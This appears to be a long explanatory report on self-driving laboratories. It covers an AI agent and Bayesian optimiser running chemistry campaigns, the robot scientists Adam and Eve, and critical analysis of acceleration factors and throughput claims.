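| Experiment | Chosen by | Catalyst | TFAA | Light | Minutes | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Organic dye | 2.2 | 50% | 30 | 0% |
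| 2 | Agent | Ruthenium chloride salt | 0.9 | 75% | 10 | 30.0% |
| 7 | Optimiser | Same as 2 | 0.9 | 100% | 2 | 15.2% |
| 12 | Optimiser | Same as 2 | 0.9 | 75% | 15 | 33.0% |
| 17 | Optimiser | Same as 2 | 1.6 | 50% | 16 | 48.5% |
| 20 | Optimiser | Same as 2 | 1.4 | 25% | 19 | 0% |
| 21 | Optimiser, yield only | Same as 2 | 2.0 | 50% | 14 | 58.8% |

A yield of zero can mean that either the reaction or the measurement failed. After experiment 1, the operator asked the agent to investigate. The agent analysed the raw spectrum and found only noise where the product's signal should have been. Experiment 17 initially failed an automatic quality check, so the agent's program paused and the operator decided to repeat it.

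After 20 experiments, the operator told the agent to pursue yield alone. The agent moved the existing results into a new campaign. The optimiser's first suggestion used about 25% more TFAA and 50% more catalyst than experiment 17, and gave the best yield of the campaign. Several later experiments failed or gave doubtful zero yields. A technician prepared the robot again and advised discarding the doubtful results. The operators stopped soon afterwards, when the robot's control service became unreachable.

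The robot was busy for 34 of the campaign's 128 hours, and the agent for a little over two. The robot was idle for the other 94, mostly at night and during a 45-hour stop for hardware preparation. An infinitely fast agent would therefore have saved only about two hours, while a robot that needed less attention could have saved most of the 94.

A human-directed campaign on the same robot, also using Bayesian optimisation, reached 63.9 percent after 23 experiments and 70.9 percent after 50. Möller and colleagues rightly say that one pair of campaigns cannot show which approach searches better, but the record suggests one reason for the lower yield. All 17 of the optimiser's experiments used the same catalyst and oxidant, and none used more than 2.3 equivalents of TFAA. The best human-directed run used 3.5, the maximum the agent's search allowed. The green score penalised TFAA, and only three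 valid experiments took place after the operator dropped that score. The optimiser may therefore have missed the highest yield partly because it followed the brief.

### Why the agent uses a separate optimiser

Möller and colleagues cite two studies that suggest caution about relying on a language model's knowledge of chemistry to propose each experiment directly. Gupta and colleagues randomly shuffled the measured results before showing them to an agent and found that it performed about as well as it did with the real results. Its choices evidently came from its training rather than the new data, which is fine for familiar chemistry but not for a reaction that nobody has studied. In a search for catalysts, Cooper and colleagues found that a language model concentrated on a narrow group of mixtures. Human experts, also limited to 160 experiments, tried a wider range and found a catalyst that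 was more active on average.

However, the experts in Cooper's study spent 34.7 person-hours on reasoning, compared with about one hour for the model. This speed is useful when a robot would otherwise wait for a decision. Combining the two methods lets the agent handle the brief, the code and unexpected problems, while the optimiser learns from the numerical results. The agent can still overrule the optimiser when there is a good reason. In the campaign with the misrecorded failures, which aimed for a particular droplet shape on a surface, the agent chose the last mixture and slightly improved on the optimiser's best.

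### From Adam to language-model agents

According to King, who led the work on the robot scientists Adam and Eve, Jan Żytkow and colleagues first used an AI system to control laboratory equipment directly in 1990. Adam, which King and colleagues described in papers from 2004 and 2009, went further and ran the whole loop. It stored facts about yeast as logical statements, proposed which genes might be responsible for particular enzymes, and tested these proposals by growing yeast strains that lacked those genes.

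Eve, from 2015, searched for drugs by testing some compounds, learning which chemical features went with activity, and using that to choose the next ones. *Genesis* (2024) says Eve's most significant discovery was that triclosan, an antimicrobial in some toothpastes, blocks an enzyme that malaria parasites need, including in drug-resistant strains. King regards Eve as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories, and Adam as the ancestor of machines that reason about hypotheses.

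In 2020, Benjamin Burger, Andrew Cooper and colleagues at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robotic chemist, a wheeled robot with one arm that moved around an ordinary laboratory and used instruments designed for people. The robot used Bayesian optimisation to choose experiments in a search for better catalysts for making hydrogen from water with light. Language-model agents followed in 2023 with Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to read instrument manuals, write code and run chemical reactions. GPT-5 has since directed several rounds of protein-production experiments at a cloud laboratory.

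### Optimising a recipe and investigating a question

RoboChem-Flex searched for a better version of a known reaction, with the variables and the measure of success agreed in advance. It produced a recipe, and finding out why more TFAA helped would take different experiments. To investigate an open question, a laboratory has to propose an explanation, work out what it predicts, and design a test that the explanation could fail.

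A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden does a limited version of this. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes it as an updated Eve with language models and automated reasoning. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), the system used a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast. A program looked for logical patterns in these facts and linked them to measured levels of amino acids, which produced 1,933 hypotheses. One was that yeast with less of the amino acid arginine would resist caffeine better.

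Agents based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, designed a test for each selected hypothesis and wrote it in a form the machines could read. For arginine, they reversed the prediction and tested whether adding arginine would make caffeine more harmful. Each plan included a control, a different amino acid that was expected to have no such effect. After a person checked the plan for safety, robots grew the yeast for 20 hours, measured its growth and prepared the cells for chemical analysis.

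The system assessed nine hypotheses, one of them using data it already had. The effect on growth went in the predicted direction in three cases, but the added substance built up inside the cells as predicted only in the arginine case. The proposed explanation for the other two is therefore doubtful. After a wrong prediction about formic acid, the system analysed the chemicals in the cells and formed a new hypothesis, that aminoadipate would protect them. In a new experiment aminoadipate partly did, although it was itself highly toxic to the yeast.

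This is closer to investigation than a search for the best yield is, but people had fixed the form of the hypotheses in advance. Every tested hypothesis linked the amount of one substance in the cell to resistance to one stress. When Brunnsåker and colleagues tried hypotheses with combined conditions, the language models sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong. The project also illustrates the experimental bottleneck. Growing the yeast takes 20 hours per hypothesis, so growing it for all 1,933 hypotheses one after another would take more than four years.

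### Degrees of autonomy

Researchers have proposed several scales of laboratory autonomy, often modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. A simple way to compare laboratories is to ask which decisions people leave to the machines:

- In ordinary automation, people choose every experiment and robots carry it out.
- In a basic self-driving laboratory, such as Eve or the mobile chemist, software chooses experiments within limits that people have set.
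- With an agent such as La Agente Óptima, software also helps to set those limits and can suggest changing them. In the droplet campaign, the agent concluded that the target was probably out of reach with the two available ingredients and recommended trying others.
- With Adam and the Chalmers system, software also generates the hypotheses.

None of these machines decides which field of science is worth studying. King says in Wik's article that people remain essential for setting priorities, judging the wider significance of results and providing ethical oversight.

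A laboratory with a high place on this list may still need people to do physical work. The Chalmers system generated its own hypotheses, but people sometimes had to carry plates from one machine to another. An Eve-like system that only optimises might need less help if all its machines were connected. The amount of physical help a laboratory needs often affects the speed of research more than its place on the list does, because even a robot with advanced software sits idle while it waits for somebody to move a plate.

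### Physical tasks that remain hard

Robots are good at moving measured amounts of thin liquids between standard containers. Powders are harder, because they clump, stick to surfaces and flow differently from one chemical to the next. Thick liquids cling to pipette tips. Solids can also block the narrow tubes of a machine like RoboChem-Flex, which limits the reactions it can run. Even with liquids, cleaning uses a lot of solvent. For each 0.65-millilitre reaction, the robot used 15 millilitres of solvent to rinse the tubes, on top of the 10 that carried the reaction mixture through them.

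Purification is another difficulty, because the best method may differ from one molecule to the next. RoboChem-Flex measured the yield in the unpurified mixture and did not isolate the product. That is enough to compare reaction conditions, but a biologist who wants to test a new molecule needs a clean sample. In biology, people still do most of the dissection and animal surgery, and most of the work of rescuing cell cultures that look unhealthy.

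Many of the jobs still left to people are mundane. At Chalmers, people prepared stock solutions and reference samples, and moved files between machines that had no network connection. Brunnsåker and colleagues think that custom robots or a better layout could eliminate the plate transfers. That seems likely for a procedure repeated thousands of times. But if a laboratory will use a procedure only twice, building and testing the automation may take longer than doing the work by hand, and research on an open question often needs a new procedure as soon as the first results come in.

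## How many experiments does choosing by algorithm save?

Suppose a chemist searches for a high-yielding recipe twice, once with Bayesian optimisation picking each experiment and once with the settings drawn at random. The table shows when each search first reached its best yields.

| Experiments completed | Best yield so far, algorithm | Best yield so far, random |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 70% | 56% |
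| 48 | 75% | 70% |
| 240 | 75% | 75% |

The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a target, divided by the number the tested method needs:

AF = n(reference) / n(tested)

The enhancement factor compares the best results after the same number of experiments, *n*:

EF(n) = best result of the tested method / best result of the reference method

The acceleration factor here is 48/12, or 4, for a target of 70 percent and 240/48, or 5, for a target of 75 percent. The enhancement factor is 1.25 after 12 experiments, 1.07 after 48 and exactly 1 after 240. All five numbers come from the same two campaigns, so a claim that an algorithm is "five times faster" means little without the target.

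### What laboratories have reported

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, collected the published figures. They searched Scopus, a database of research papers, for "self-driving lab" and found 111 studies, of which only about 40 percent had benchmarked performance directly. Their review covers 42 studies with 63 benchmarks and lists 33 acceleration factors. These range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. (Laboratories decide for themselves whether to run a benchmark and publish it, so disappointing results may be missing.)

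The factor tends to rise with the number of variables, probably because random search gets worse so quickly. If good recipes occupy a fifth of the range of each variable, a random pick succeeds one time in five with one variable, but one time in 3,125 with five. An optimiser can use failed experiments to work out which way to adjust the variables. The trend is loose, since the lowest factor comes from a search with one variable but the highest comes from one with only four.

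The enhancement factor usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 50 to 100 for a recipe with five variables. After that, random search gradually catches up. When researchers measured the property itself, such as strength or yield, the factors were between 1 and 2. Some studies instead counted the good candidates each method found, and their factors reached 23.

The numbers are small partly because the enhancement factor has a limit. After one experiment, a random search will typically have found a middling result, so the factor can't be much larger than the best possible result divided by the median one. If the median recipe yields 50 percent and the best yields 75, the limit is about 1.5 for any algorithm.

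### What the algorithms were compared with

Adesiji and colleagues conclude that self-driving laboratories are on average six times faster than random sampling. But only 19 of their 33 figures use random search as the reference. Sorting the figures by reference method gives this:

| Reference method | Figures | Median acceleration factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 19 | 5 | 2 to 100 |
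| Grids and other evenly spread designs | 6 | 35 | 2.5 to 61 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4 to 20 |
| People | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 in both |

Random search is a convenient baseline because its performance is easy to predict. If a fraction *p* of all recipes is good enough, the chance that *n* random experiments miss them all is (1 − p)^n. It therefore takes 69 experiments to have an even chance of finding one of the best 1 percent of recipes, and 693 for the best 0.1 percent. So a large acceleration factor can simply mean that good recipes are rare. It doesn't show how the algorithm compares with a chemist, who would never choose at random.

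Acceleration factors for the same target can be multiplied or divided. If an algorithm is six times as fast as random search and an expert is three times as fast, the algorithm is only twice as fast as the expert.

Most of the comparisons also involved no new experiments. In 19 of the 33 cases, researchers replayed old data by letting the algorithm look up each result in a table of finished experiments, or in a model fitted to one. Another seven used computer simulations. The factor of 100 comes from a replay in which an optimiser searching for recipes for palladium films needed 100 lookups to match 10,000 random ones. Replays take little work and the best answer is known, but the algorithm can choose only from recipes that somebody has already tried or modelled.

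The remaining seven figures are listed under real experiments. Their median is 18, higher than for the replays, but four of the seven use grids or similar designs as the reference. Two of those four, 18 and 56, come from the same study of the toughness of printed structures, scored against different targets.

### The battery robot and the graduate student

One of the two comparisons with people is doubtful. The review lists a factor of 1.3 for "random search vs. human" from a battery study, but doesn't make clear which was ahead. The original paper, *Autonomous optimization of non-aqueous Li-ion battery electrolytes via robotic experimentation* (Dave, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), describes Clio, a robot that mixes electrolytes (the liquids that carry charge inside a battery) and measures how well they conduct. The optimiser settled on the best mixture within 15 of its 42 experiments. The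 paper's headline six-fold acceleration is relative to random search, in simulated campaigns.

The robot's advantage over people is in running experiments rather than choosing them. It probably makes more measurements per day than a person, and it uses about 30 percent as much liquid. An earlier version of the paper, *Autonomous optimization of nonaqueous battery electrolytes via robotic experimentation and machine learning* (2021), estimates that Clio needs about 33 percent fewer work-days than a graduate student to do the same 40 experiments, based on one co-author's record of the time such work took. It also says Clio needs a third as many samples as a person, but that comparison is with an assumed plan to test five levels of each of three variables, or 125 mixtures, and no chemist competed.

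The optimiser's advantage in the study also depends on how close the search must get to the best possible conductivity. Up to 95 percent of the best, the optimiser has almost no advantage over random search. The acceleration factor is about 6 at 98.5 percent and 10 at the optimum. After 40 experiments, the optimiser's best mixture is only about 2.5 percent better than the one random search finds.

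### Algorithms against chemists

In the review's other comparison with people, Nakayama and colleagues simulated a search for the best temperature at which to make a material. Human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and Bayesian optimisation needed ten, which gives the factor of 1.3. The algorithm did this well only with suitable settings. With only one variable, a person can plot the results and see where the peak must be, so Adesiji and colleagues expect the algorithm's lead to grow in more complicated searches.

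The best test of how many experiments an algorithm saves is a game that Shields, Stevens and colleagues describe in *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*. They took a reaction with five variables (base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature) and ran all 1,728 combinations in advance. Fifty chemists and engineers from the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb and four universities then tried to find the combination with the best yield. Each player could choose five experiments per round for up to 20 rounds, and saw the real results. The Bayesian optimiser played 50 times under the same limits, starting each time from five random experiments.

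The chemists were ahead at first. According to Adesiji and colleagues, their yields were 15 percent higher over the first five experiments, but the optimiser's average had overtaken theirs by the fifteenth. Shields and colleagues found the optimiser's lead statistically significant only after the fifth round, or 25 experiments. It reached the best yield in every game, usually within 50 experiments, whereas 28 of the 50 chemists came within 1 percent of it. (The review says that none of the experts found the optimum, which may be true of the exact recipe but makes the chemists sound worse than they were.)

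Many players stopped early, thinking they had finished. When Shields and colleagues assumed that every such player would have reached 100 percent in the next round, the difference between the chemists and the optimiser disappeared. That assumption is far too generous, but the result suggests that the optimiser did better partly because it ran for more rounds. It also was not biased towards familiar ingredients. All three of the best recipes used an unconventional ligand, which the optimiser found quickly.

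For the same reaction, random search would need about 360 experiments for an even chance of finding one of those three recipes. The optimiser's acceleration factor over random search is therefore at least 7, but more than half of the chemists got almost the same yield within their 100 experiments. The conditions also favoured the optimiser in some ways, because players could not consult the literature and the team had tuned the optimiser's settings on six other palladium-catalysed reactions.

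In *Nature*'s *Peer Review File*, a referee of the first draft objected that real chemists face at least eight variables and perhaps millions of combinations, and that running every reaction beforehand defeats the purpose of an algorithm meant to avoid doing so. The objection is fair, but a larger search might well favour the optimiser over the chemists. The published version adds two reactions that the team optimised without running every combination first.

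### Language models as planners

The chemists' early lead came from knowing some chemistry, and language models are trained on text that includes some too. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (2025) compares language models with Bayesian optimisation and random search on six datasets of 768 to 5,684 completed reactions. The language models did best where the variables were choices among many ingredients, such as which catalyst to pair with which solvent. A statistical model starts with little information about which ingredients resemble each other, whereas a language model has been trained on text about them.

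This comparison is stronger than most in the review because the reference is a good optimiser. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) argues that comparison with a good optimiser should be the standard, since beating random search shows little about whether a language model's knowledge helps. But these tests are also replays, and a model may have been trained on text about the reactions it is tested on. It could then do well without learning from the results, as the agent did in Gupta and colleagues' shuffling experiment.

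Evidence from new experiments is less favourable. In the catalyst search by Cooper and colleagues, the human experts beat the language model. Iron Mind, a public platform released by the team that ran the six-dataset comparison, lets people, algorithms and language models attempt the same searches, so better comparisons with experts may follow.

### Experiments that nobody counts

Before an optimiser can start, somebody has to decide which ingredients and ranges it may try. *Synergizing Chemical and AI Communities for Advancing Laboratories of the Future* describes chemists making this choice based on similar reactions, their understanding of the mechanism, and intuition. The choice often requires preliminary experiments too, and Adesiji and colleagues note that benchmarks often leave these out, although they may involve substantial work.

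Suppose random search needs 120 experiments and an algorithm needs 20, but each first requires 60 experiments for set-up. Including the set-up lowers the acceleration factor from 6 (120/20) to 2.25 (180/80). If the laboratory uses the same set-up for ten such searches, the factor rises to about 4.8.

The quantum-dot laboratory Smart Dope is an extreme case. Its researchers ran 150 evenly spread experiments, and the brightest dots had a quantum yield of 151 percent. (Yields can exceed 100 percent because these dots can emit two photons for each one they absorb.) The optimiser then reached 158 percent in four more experiments, and the review records an acceleration factor of 150/4, or 37.5. But the optimiser had learned from the first 150 experiments. Reaching 158 percent therefore took 154 experiments in total, so the optimiser improved the yield slightly but saved no experiments.

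Measurement noise also increases the number of experiments needed. If one recipe truly yields 2 percentage points more than another, and each measurement has a typical error of 3 points, testing each recipe once will pick the wrong one about a third of the time. Testing each recipe nine times reduces this to about 8 percent, but takes 18 experiments instead of two. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, noise delayed the point of greatest benefit, most of all in searches where small changes to the recipe had large effects. A replay can hide some of the effect of noise, because looking up the same experiment twice gives the same result.

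Fewer experiments don't always mean less time, either. The grid in the toughness study had 600 designs, each tested three times. None of these tests depended on another, so a big enough laboratory could have run all 1,800 at once. An optimiser that needs 18 times fewer tests but chooses them one by one has to run 100 tests in sequence. Choosing in batches helps, but each batch still takes as long as the experiment itself. *Bayesian Optimization in Bioprocess Engineering* describes a robot that searched for better ways to turn stem cells into retinal cells. Its cultures scored 88 percent higher than the best earlier manual ones. The robot tested only 143 of 200 million possible conditions, but the search still took 111 days.

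### Information per unit of cost

An experiment that fails to improve the yield can still be useful, because it shows where not to look. Neither the acceleration factor nor the enhancement factor gives credit for this. *Return on Experiment* (2026) proposes a measure that does:

RoE = ΔI / C

Here ΔI is the information gained, for example the fall in the model's average uncertainty, and C is the time, materials, money or computing used.

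The temperature search in the previous section shows how this changes the ranking. After one result at 70 °C, the chemist could try 75, 90 or 110 °C. A test at 75 °C would reduce the model's variance (the square of its uncertainty), averaged over those three temperatures, by 48 units. A test at 90 °C would reduce it by 83 units, and one at 110 °C by 95. Expected improvement was highest at 90 °C, but a test at 110 °C would reduce the model's uncertainty most, even if the yield there turned out to be zero. If the test at 110 °C took two hours and the one at 90 °C took an hour and a half, 90 °C would rank first again, with a reduction of about 55 units per hour against 48.

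The weakness is that the proposal relies on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. An overconfident model will show a large fall in uncertainty whether or not it has learned anything true, so the proposal requires laboratories to report how well the model's stated uncertainty matches its actual errors. Laboratories would also have to agree on how to weigh an hour of robot time against a gram of catalyst.

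### Optimisation and open-ended discovery

All of these figures come from searches in which people had already chosen the variables and the measure of success. A researcher who asks why a drug damages the liver has no list of 1,728 possible answers, and one result may change the question or require an instrument the laboratory doesn't own. An acceleration factor is defined only for a target that both methods can reach, so it often has no clear meaning for this kind of work. Applying the median of 6 to science as a whole would be a mistake.

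The boundary isn't sharp, however. *Discovery of novel glycosylation methods using Bayesian optimization* describes a search for new ways to attach sugars to other molecules. The algorithm proposed ten random experiments and then batches of five, and chemists carried them all out by hand. About a quarter of the algorithm's choices were exploratory. The work led to a new method that uses lithium salts to control the orientation of the bond. An optimiser can therefore find something new if people give it a wide enough choice of ingredients, but it can't try ingredients they haven't listed.

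## How many experiments do autonomous laboratories run?

Choosing experiments well reduces the number a project needs, and robots may also complete more of them per day. The Liverpool team behind the mobile robotic chemist estimated that it works 1,000 times faster than a person. Scientific American reports that Berkeley's A-Lab iterates at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, and that the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. These figures count different things, so it helps to start with what a laboratory should report.

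### Seven measures

Volk and Abolhasani propose seven measures in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (2024). Several of their examples come from AlphaFlow, their group's system for growing nanocrystals in droplets that move through narrow tubes.

- **Degree of autonomy.** At the lowest level, people carry data between the algorithm and the machines. In a closed loop, nobody intervenes.
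- **Operational lifetime**, with and without help. AlphaFlow can run alone for two days, after which one ingredient spoils. If somebody replaces that ingredient every two days, it can run for a month.
- **Throughput**, both theoretical and demonstrated. AlphaFlow can take more than 1,200 measurements an hour at full speed, but it took about 100 an hour in the longer reactions that the group studied.
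- **Precision**, meaning how much the results vary when the laboratory repeats an experiment. The repeats should come between other experiments, as they would in real use.
- **Material usage**, including what the laboratory uses for cleaning. The best systems in the survey use 0.06 to 0.2 millilitres per sample. RoboChem-Flex uses more than 25, nearly all of it solvent.
- **Accessible parameter space**, the range of conditions the machines can reach.
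- **Optimisation efficiency**, which covers the comparisons with random search and other methods in the previous section.

Few laboratories reported all this. Of the 17 studies that Volk and Abolhasani surveyed, 71 percent gave no data on precision and none quantified the accessible parameter space. Reporting practice is still unsettled, and *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a benchmark that would record timing, reproducibility, safety violations and recovery from faults. The paper presents any throughput gain from its own control system as a hypothesis still to be tested.

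### The slowest station

A laboratory's theoretical throughput depends on its slowest station. If a station has *m* machines, and each takes *t* hours to process a batch of *b* samples, the station can handle at most

24 × m × b / t

samples a day. Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, give the times for a version of the A-Lab inside a sealed box of nitrogen, which they built for materials that air would spoil.

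| Stage | Time | Samples at once | Most samples a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing out powders | 19 minutes | 1 | 76 |
| Mixing | 20 minutes | 1 | 72 |
| Heating | 21 hours | 12 (two furnaces of six) | 14 |
| Grinding and preparing for X-rays | 37 minutes | 1 | 39 |

The furnaces limit the laboratory to about 14 samples a day. A third furnace would raise this to 21, and with six furnaces the grinding station would become the limit. But each sample would still take more than 22 hours. Samples can share a furnace only if they need the same heating programme. If the AI's choices were so varied that only two samples could go into each furnace, the laboratory would process fewer than five a day.

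People still seal each X-ray sample under plastic film, and the electrical tests are only partly automatic. Fei and colleagues think full automation is technically feasible, but they kept the manual steps because of cost, robustness and flexibility.

### Measuring while the reaction runs

In a flow reactor, the ingredients react as they move through a heated tube. The time they spend inside is the residence time. To test one residence time, a laboratory normally sets the pumps, waits up to an hour for the output to become steady and takes a reading. NC State's *Researchers Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025) describes a way to use the waiting time. Abolhasani's group tested it on quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size.

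1. The pumps run until the output is steady at a residence time of one minute.
2. The pumps then gradually slow down, so each successive bit of liquid spends longer in the tube.
3. An optical instrument near the outlet takes readings continuously.
4. Software works out how long each bit of liquid spent reacting, and files the reading under that residence time.

Alsaiari (2025), in *Intelligent Flow Chemistry*, gives the formula for the last step. A reading taken *t* minutes after the pumps begin to slow corresponds to a residence time of

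τ = (1 − e^(−α)) × e^(−αd) × (t + τ₀/α)

Here τ₀ is the starting residence time of one minute. The pumps slow at a rate set by α, which is 0.6, and *d*, about 0.205, is the outlet tube's volume divided by the reactor's. A reading at ten minutes therefore corresponds to a residence time of 4.65 minutes. The method works only if the liquid hardly mixes along the length of the tube, so the group used a tightly coiled tube with sharp bends.

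The speedup depends on what one counts. The supplement to *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (2025) compares 15 dynamic runs, which took 360 minutes, with the 4,414 minutes that steady-state experiments would need to cover the same points at half-minute intervals. By that measure the dynamic method was 12.3 times faster, and it used 15.6 times less liquid. The researchers did not run the full set of steady-state experiments, but calculated its duration by assuming that each would take four residence times. Alsaiari, taking a reading every ten seconds, counts at least 720 data points against 15, a factor of 48. A 2025 conference abstract from the Materials Research Society puts the increase in data at over 100-fold.

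The extra points are less varied than these ratios suggest. The 15 runs covered 15 combinations of temperature and ingredients, and the hundreds of readings show how the results for each combination change with residence time. If a chemist wanted one reading per combination, at a residence time of 4.65 minutes, steady-state experiments would take about 279 minutes, less than the dynamic runs. Dynamic runs are very useful when residence time matters, because they add a whole curve for little extra time or liquid.

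Dynamic experiments are also somewhat less accurate. In 21 direct comparisons, the dynamic and steady-state readings of the dots' colour typically differed by 4.1 nanometres, while repeated steady-state experiments varied by about 1.2. After training on the dynamic data, the optimiser aimed for four colours in turn. Its first attempts were good, landing between 1.6 and 4.3 nanometres from the target, and it came within 1 nanometre of each target in ten attempts or fewer. NC State therefore overstated the result slightly when it announced that the system found the best candidates on the first try.

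### What laboratories have actually completed

The table lists campaigns with a known number of experiments. The battery-charging study is by Peter Attia and colleagues, and *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes it alongside the A-Lab's campaign.

| System | Field | Experiments | Duration | Human help | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robotic chemist | Catalysts in liquid | 688 | 8 days | About a day of set-up | One a day by hand (estimate) |
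| A-Lab, 2023 | Solid powders | About 350 | 17 days | Restocking, clearing faults | About two a day by hand (implied) |
| A-Lab in nitrogen | Air-sensitive powders | 352 | At least 26 days of heating | Sealing samples, helping with tests | – |
| Clio | Battery electrolytes | 42 | 2 working days | Preparing stock solutions | Graduate student, 1.5 times as long (estimate) |
| Attia and colleagues | Battery charging | 224 candidate schedules | 16 days | Loading batteries | Over 500 days to test every schedule in full (calculated) |
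| RoboChem-Flex with AI agent | Solution chemistry | 23 valid | 5.3 days | Operator and technician | Yield only |
| NC State flow reactor | Quantum dots | 15 dynamic runs | 6 hours | Preparing ingredients | 74 hours at steady state (calculated) |
| Stem-cell robot | Living human cells | 143 conditions | 111 days | Supplying cells and reagents | Quality only |

The mobile robot averaged 86 experiments a day, and the stem-cell robot averaged little more than one. RoboChem-Flex completed about four valid experiments a day. Each took only an hour and a half of the robot's working time, so it could run 16 a day if it never stopped. The lower figure is its effective throughput, which accounts for downtime and invalid results. Effective throughput is usually the most useful number for estimating how fast research will go, but it is often missing from announcements.

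### Faster than whom?

The mobile robotic chemist shows how much a speed ratio depends on the human baseline. Burger, Maffettone, Gusev and their colleagues report in *A mobile robotic chemist* that their robot ran 688 experiments with ten variables in eight days. Andrew Cooper, who led the work, said in BBC Science Focus' *Meet KUKA, the robot that’s tackling chemistry’s biggest challenges* that the group used to do one such experiment a day by hand. Now, he said, somebody spends a day setting up the robot and it can do 1,000 by itself.

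| What the comparison counts | Robot | Chemist | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human working time | 1 day per 1,000 experiments | 1 day per experiment | 1,000 |
| Elapsed time, chemist doing one at a time | 86 a day | 1 a day | 86 |
| Elapsed time, chemist doing two racks of 16 | 86 a day | 32 a day | 2.7 |

The first row probably explains the thousandfold estimate that Times Higher Education's *Robot scientist ‘works 1,000 times faster’ than human researchers* reports. This estimate is a fair measure of how much labour the robot saves, but the robot would deliver results closer to 86 times faster than a chemist, or over 100 times faster if the chemist took weekends off.

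The third row is for a hypothetical chemist with automatic dispensers who prepares samples in racks of 16, as the robot did. The robot is only about three times faster than that chemist, mainly because it works at night. All three rows also rest on the assumption that a person would want to do all 688 experiments. The Liverpool team thought it unlikely that anyone would have persevered, and a chemist might well have stopped earlier with a slightly worse catalyst.

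The A-Lab's hundredfold figure is harder to check because Scientific American gives no baseline for it. It may come from Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023), which states that the A-Lab can process 50 to 100 times as many samples a day as a human and that it tests 100 to 200 a day. Together, these ranges imply that a human processes about two samples a day, which looks like an estimate for one person working by hand.

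In the 2023 campaign, the A-Lab tried about 350 recipes in 17 days, or 21 a day. That is ten times the implied human rate, not 100 times, though the lab may have worked faster since. "Iterates" is also a misleading word for a count of samples, because it suggests that each result comes back sooner. A powder takes as long to react in a robot's furnace as in a person's. The A-Lab can start the next round overnight, which is a real advantage, but it would not make a chain of dependent experiments 100 times shorter.

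Other ratios have similar problems. Alsaiari writes that AlphaFlow generates data as fast as more than 100 researchers. At AlphaFlow's demonstrated rate of 100 measurements an hour, this would mean that each researcher makes about one an hour. Abolhasani's catalysis laboratory learned more in five days than researchers typically do in six months, according to Human Progress' *Self-Driving Labs Are the New AI Asset*. That is a factor of about 36 in elapsed time, but nobody timed the researchers. Clio's advantage is much smaller, a factor of 1.5, but it is based on recorded working times.

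None of these ratios includes the cost of the equipment. Scientific American describes a robotic system at the Innovative Genomics Institute in California that isolates microbes from the guts of cattle. It cost $1 million and needs one engineer and one microbiologist. That is $200,000 a year over five years, perhaps the cost of one or two more researchers. The system saves money only if it replaces at least that much work, so a laboratory that uses it only occasionally may be better off hiring people.

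### Why some fields are thousands of times faster

Recursion's 2.2 million experiments a week come to about 314,000 a day, some 15,000 times the A-Lab's rate in 2023. Each experiment takes place in one of the 1,536 wells on a plate the size of an index card, so the company needs about 1,430 plates a week, or one every seven minutes. Robots add a treatment to the cells in each well, then photograph the cells after they have had time to grow.

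The cells may need days to respond, but this hardly limits throughput because they take up so little room. In a laboratory running at a steady rate,

experiments in progress = experiments completed per day × days each one takes

If the cells need three days, Recursion must keep about 940,000 wells going at once, on roughly 610 plates. To match Recursion's rate with its 21-hour heating cycle, the nitrogen-filled A-Lab would need 275,000 crucibles in 46,000 furnaces. Robots can put small amounts of liquid into hundreds of wells on one plate, which made both Recursion's screens and OpenAI and Ginkgo's 36,000 protein-making reactions possible.

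Each well also yields only a little knowledge. Testing 10,000 compounds at six doses, with four repeats of each, uses 240,000 wells. The 2.2 million experiments that Recursion could run in a week are therefore equivalent to about nine such screens, which is still an enormous amount of testing.

Chemists can't shorten a powder's heating time in the same way. Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *The Precursor Genome*, heated samples at 2 °C a minute up to 300 °C and then at 5 °C a minute. At those rates, reaching the A-Lab's maximum of 1,100 °C takes about five hours. The samples then stay at that temperature for an hour and cool slowly. After heating, each sample has to be handled individually. In another A-Lab project, *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (2026), a robot arm took each sample through grinding and X-ray preparation one step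 at a time.

Thin films pose a different difficulty, because each film passes through many machines and any of them can hold up the rest. *Self-Driving Laboratories for Development of New Functional Materials and Optimizing Known Reactions* lists the steps at *Ada*, a laboratory for solar-cell materials. *Ada* mixes an ink, spins it into a film and heats it, then photographs the film, records its spectrum and measures how well it conducts. Software then chooses the next film.

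Sometimes the measurement is the slowest step. Canty, Bennett and colleagues note in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that measuring a spectrum takes seconds, but testing whether a material stays stable in air can take years. Measuring a battery's lifetime is also slow, because it means charging and discharging the battery until it fails. Attia and colleagues avoided most of that wait by training a model to predict a battery's lifetime from its early cycles. Such predictions may be wrong for a new kind of battery, so the team still had to check them by running some batteries until they failed.

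Experiments on living organisms can be slow even when a laboratory runs many at once. The robot scientist Adam could start more than 1,000 yeast experiments a day, but each lasted up to five days. Adam would have suited a biologist comparing 5,000 strains, but ten experiments that each depended on the previous result could have taken seven weeks.

### What the extra data have produced

The mobile robot found catalyst mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with. That is a useful result, but the size of the improvement depends partly on how good the starting mixtures were.

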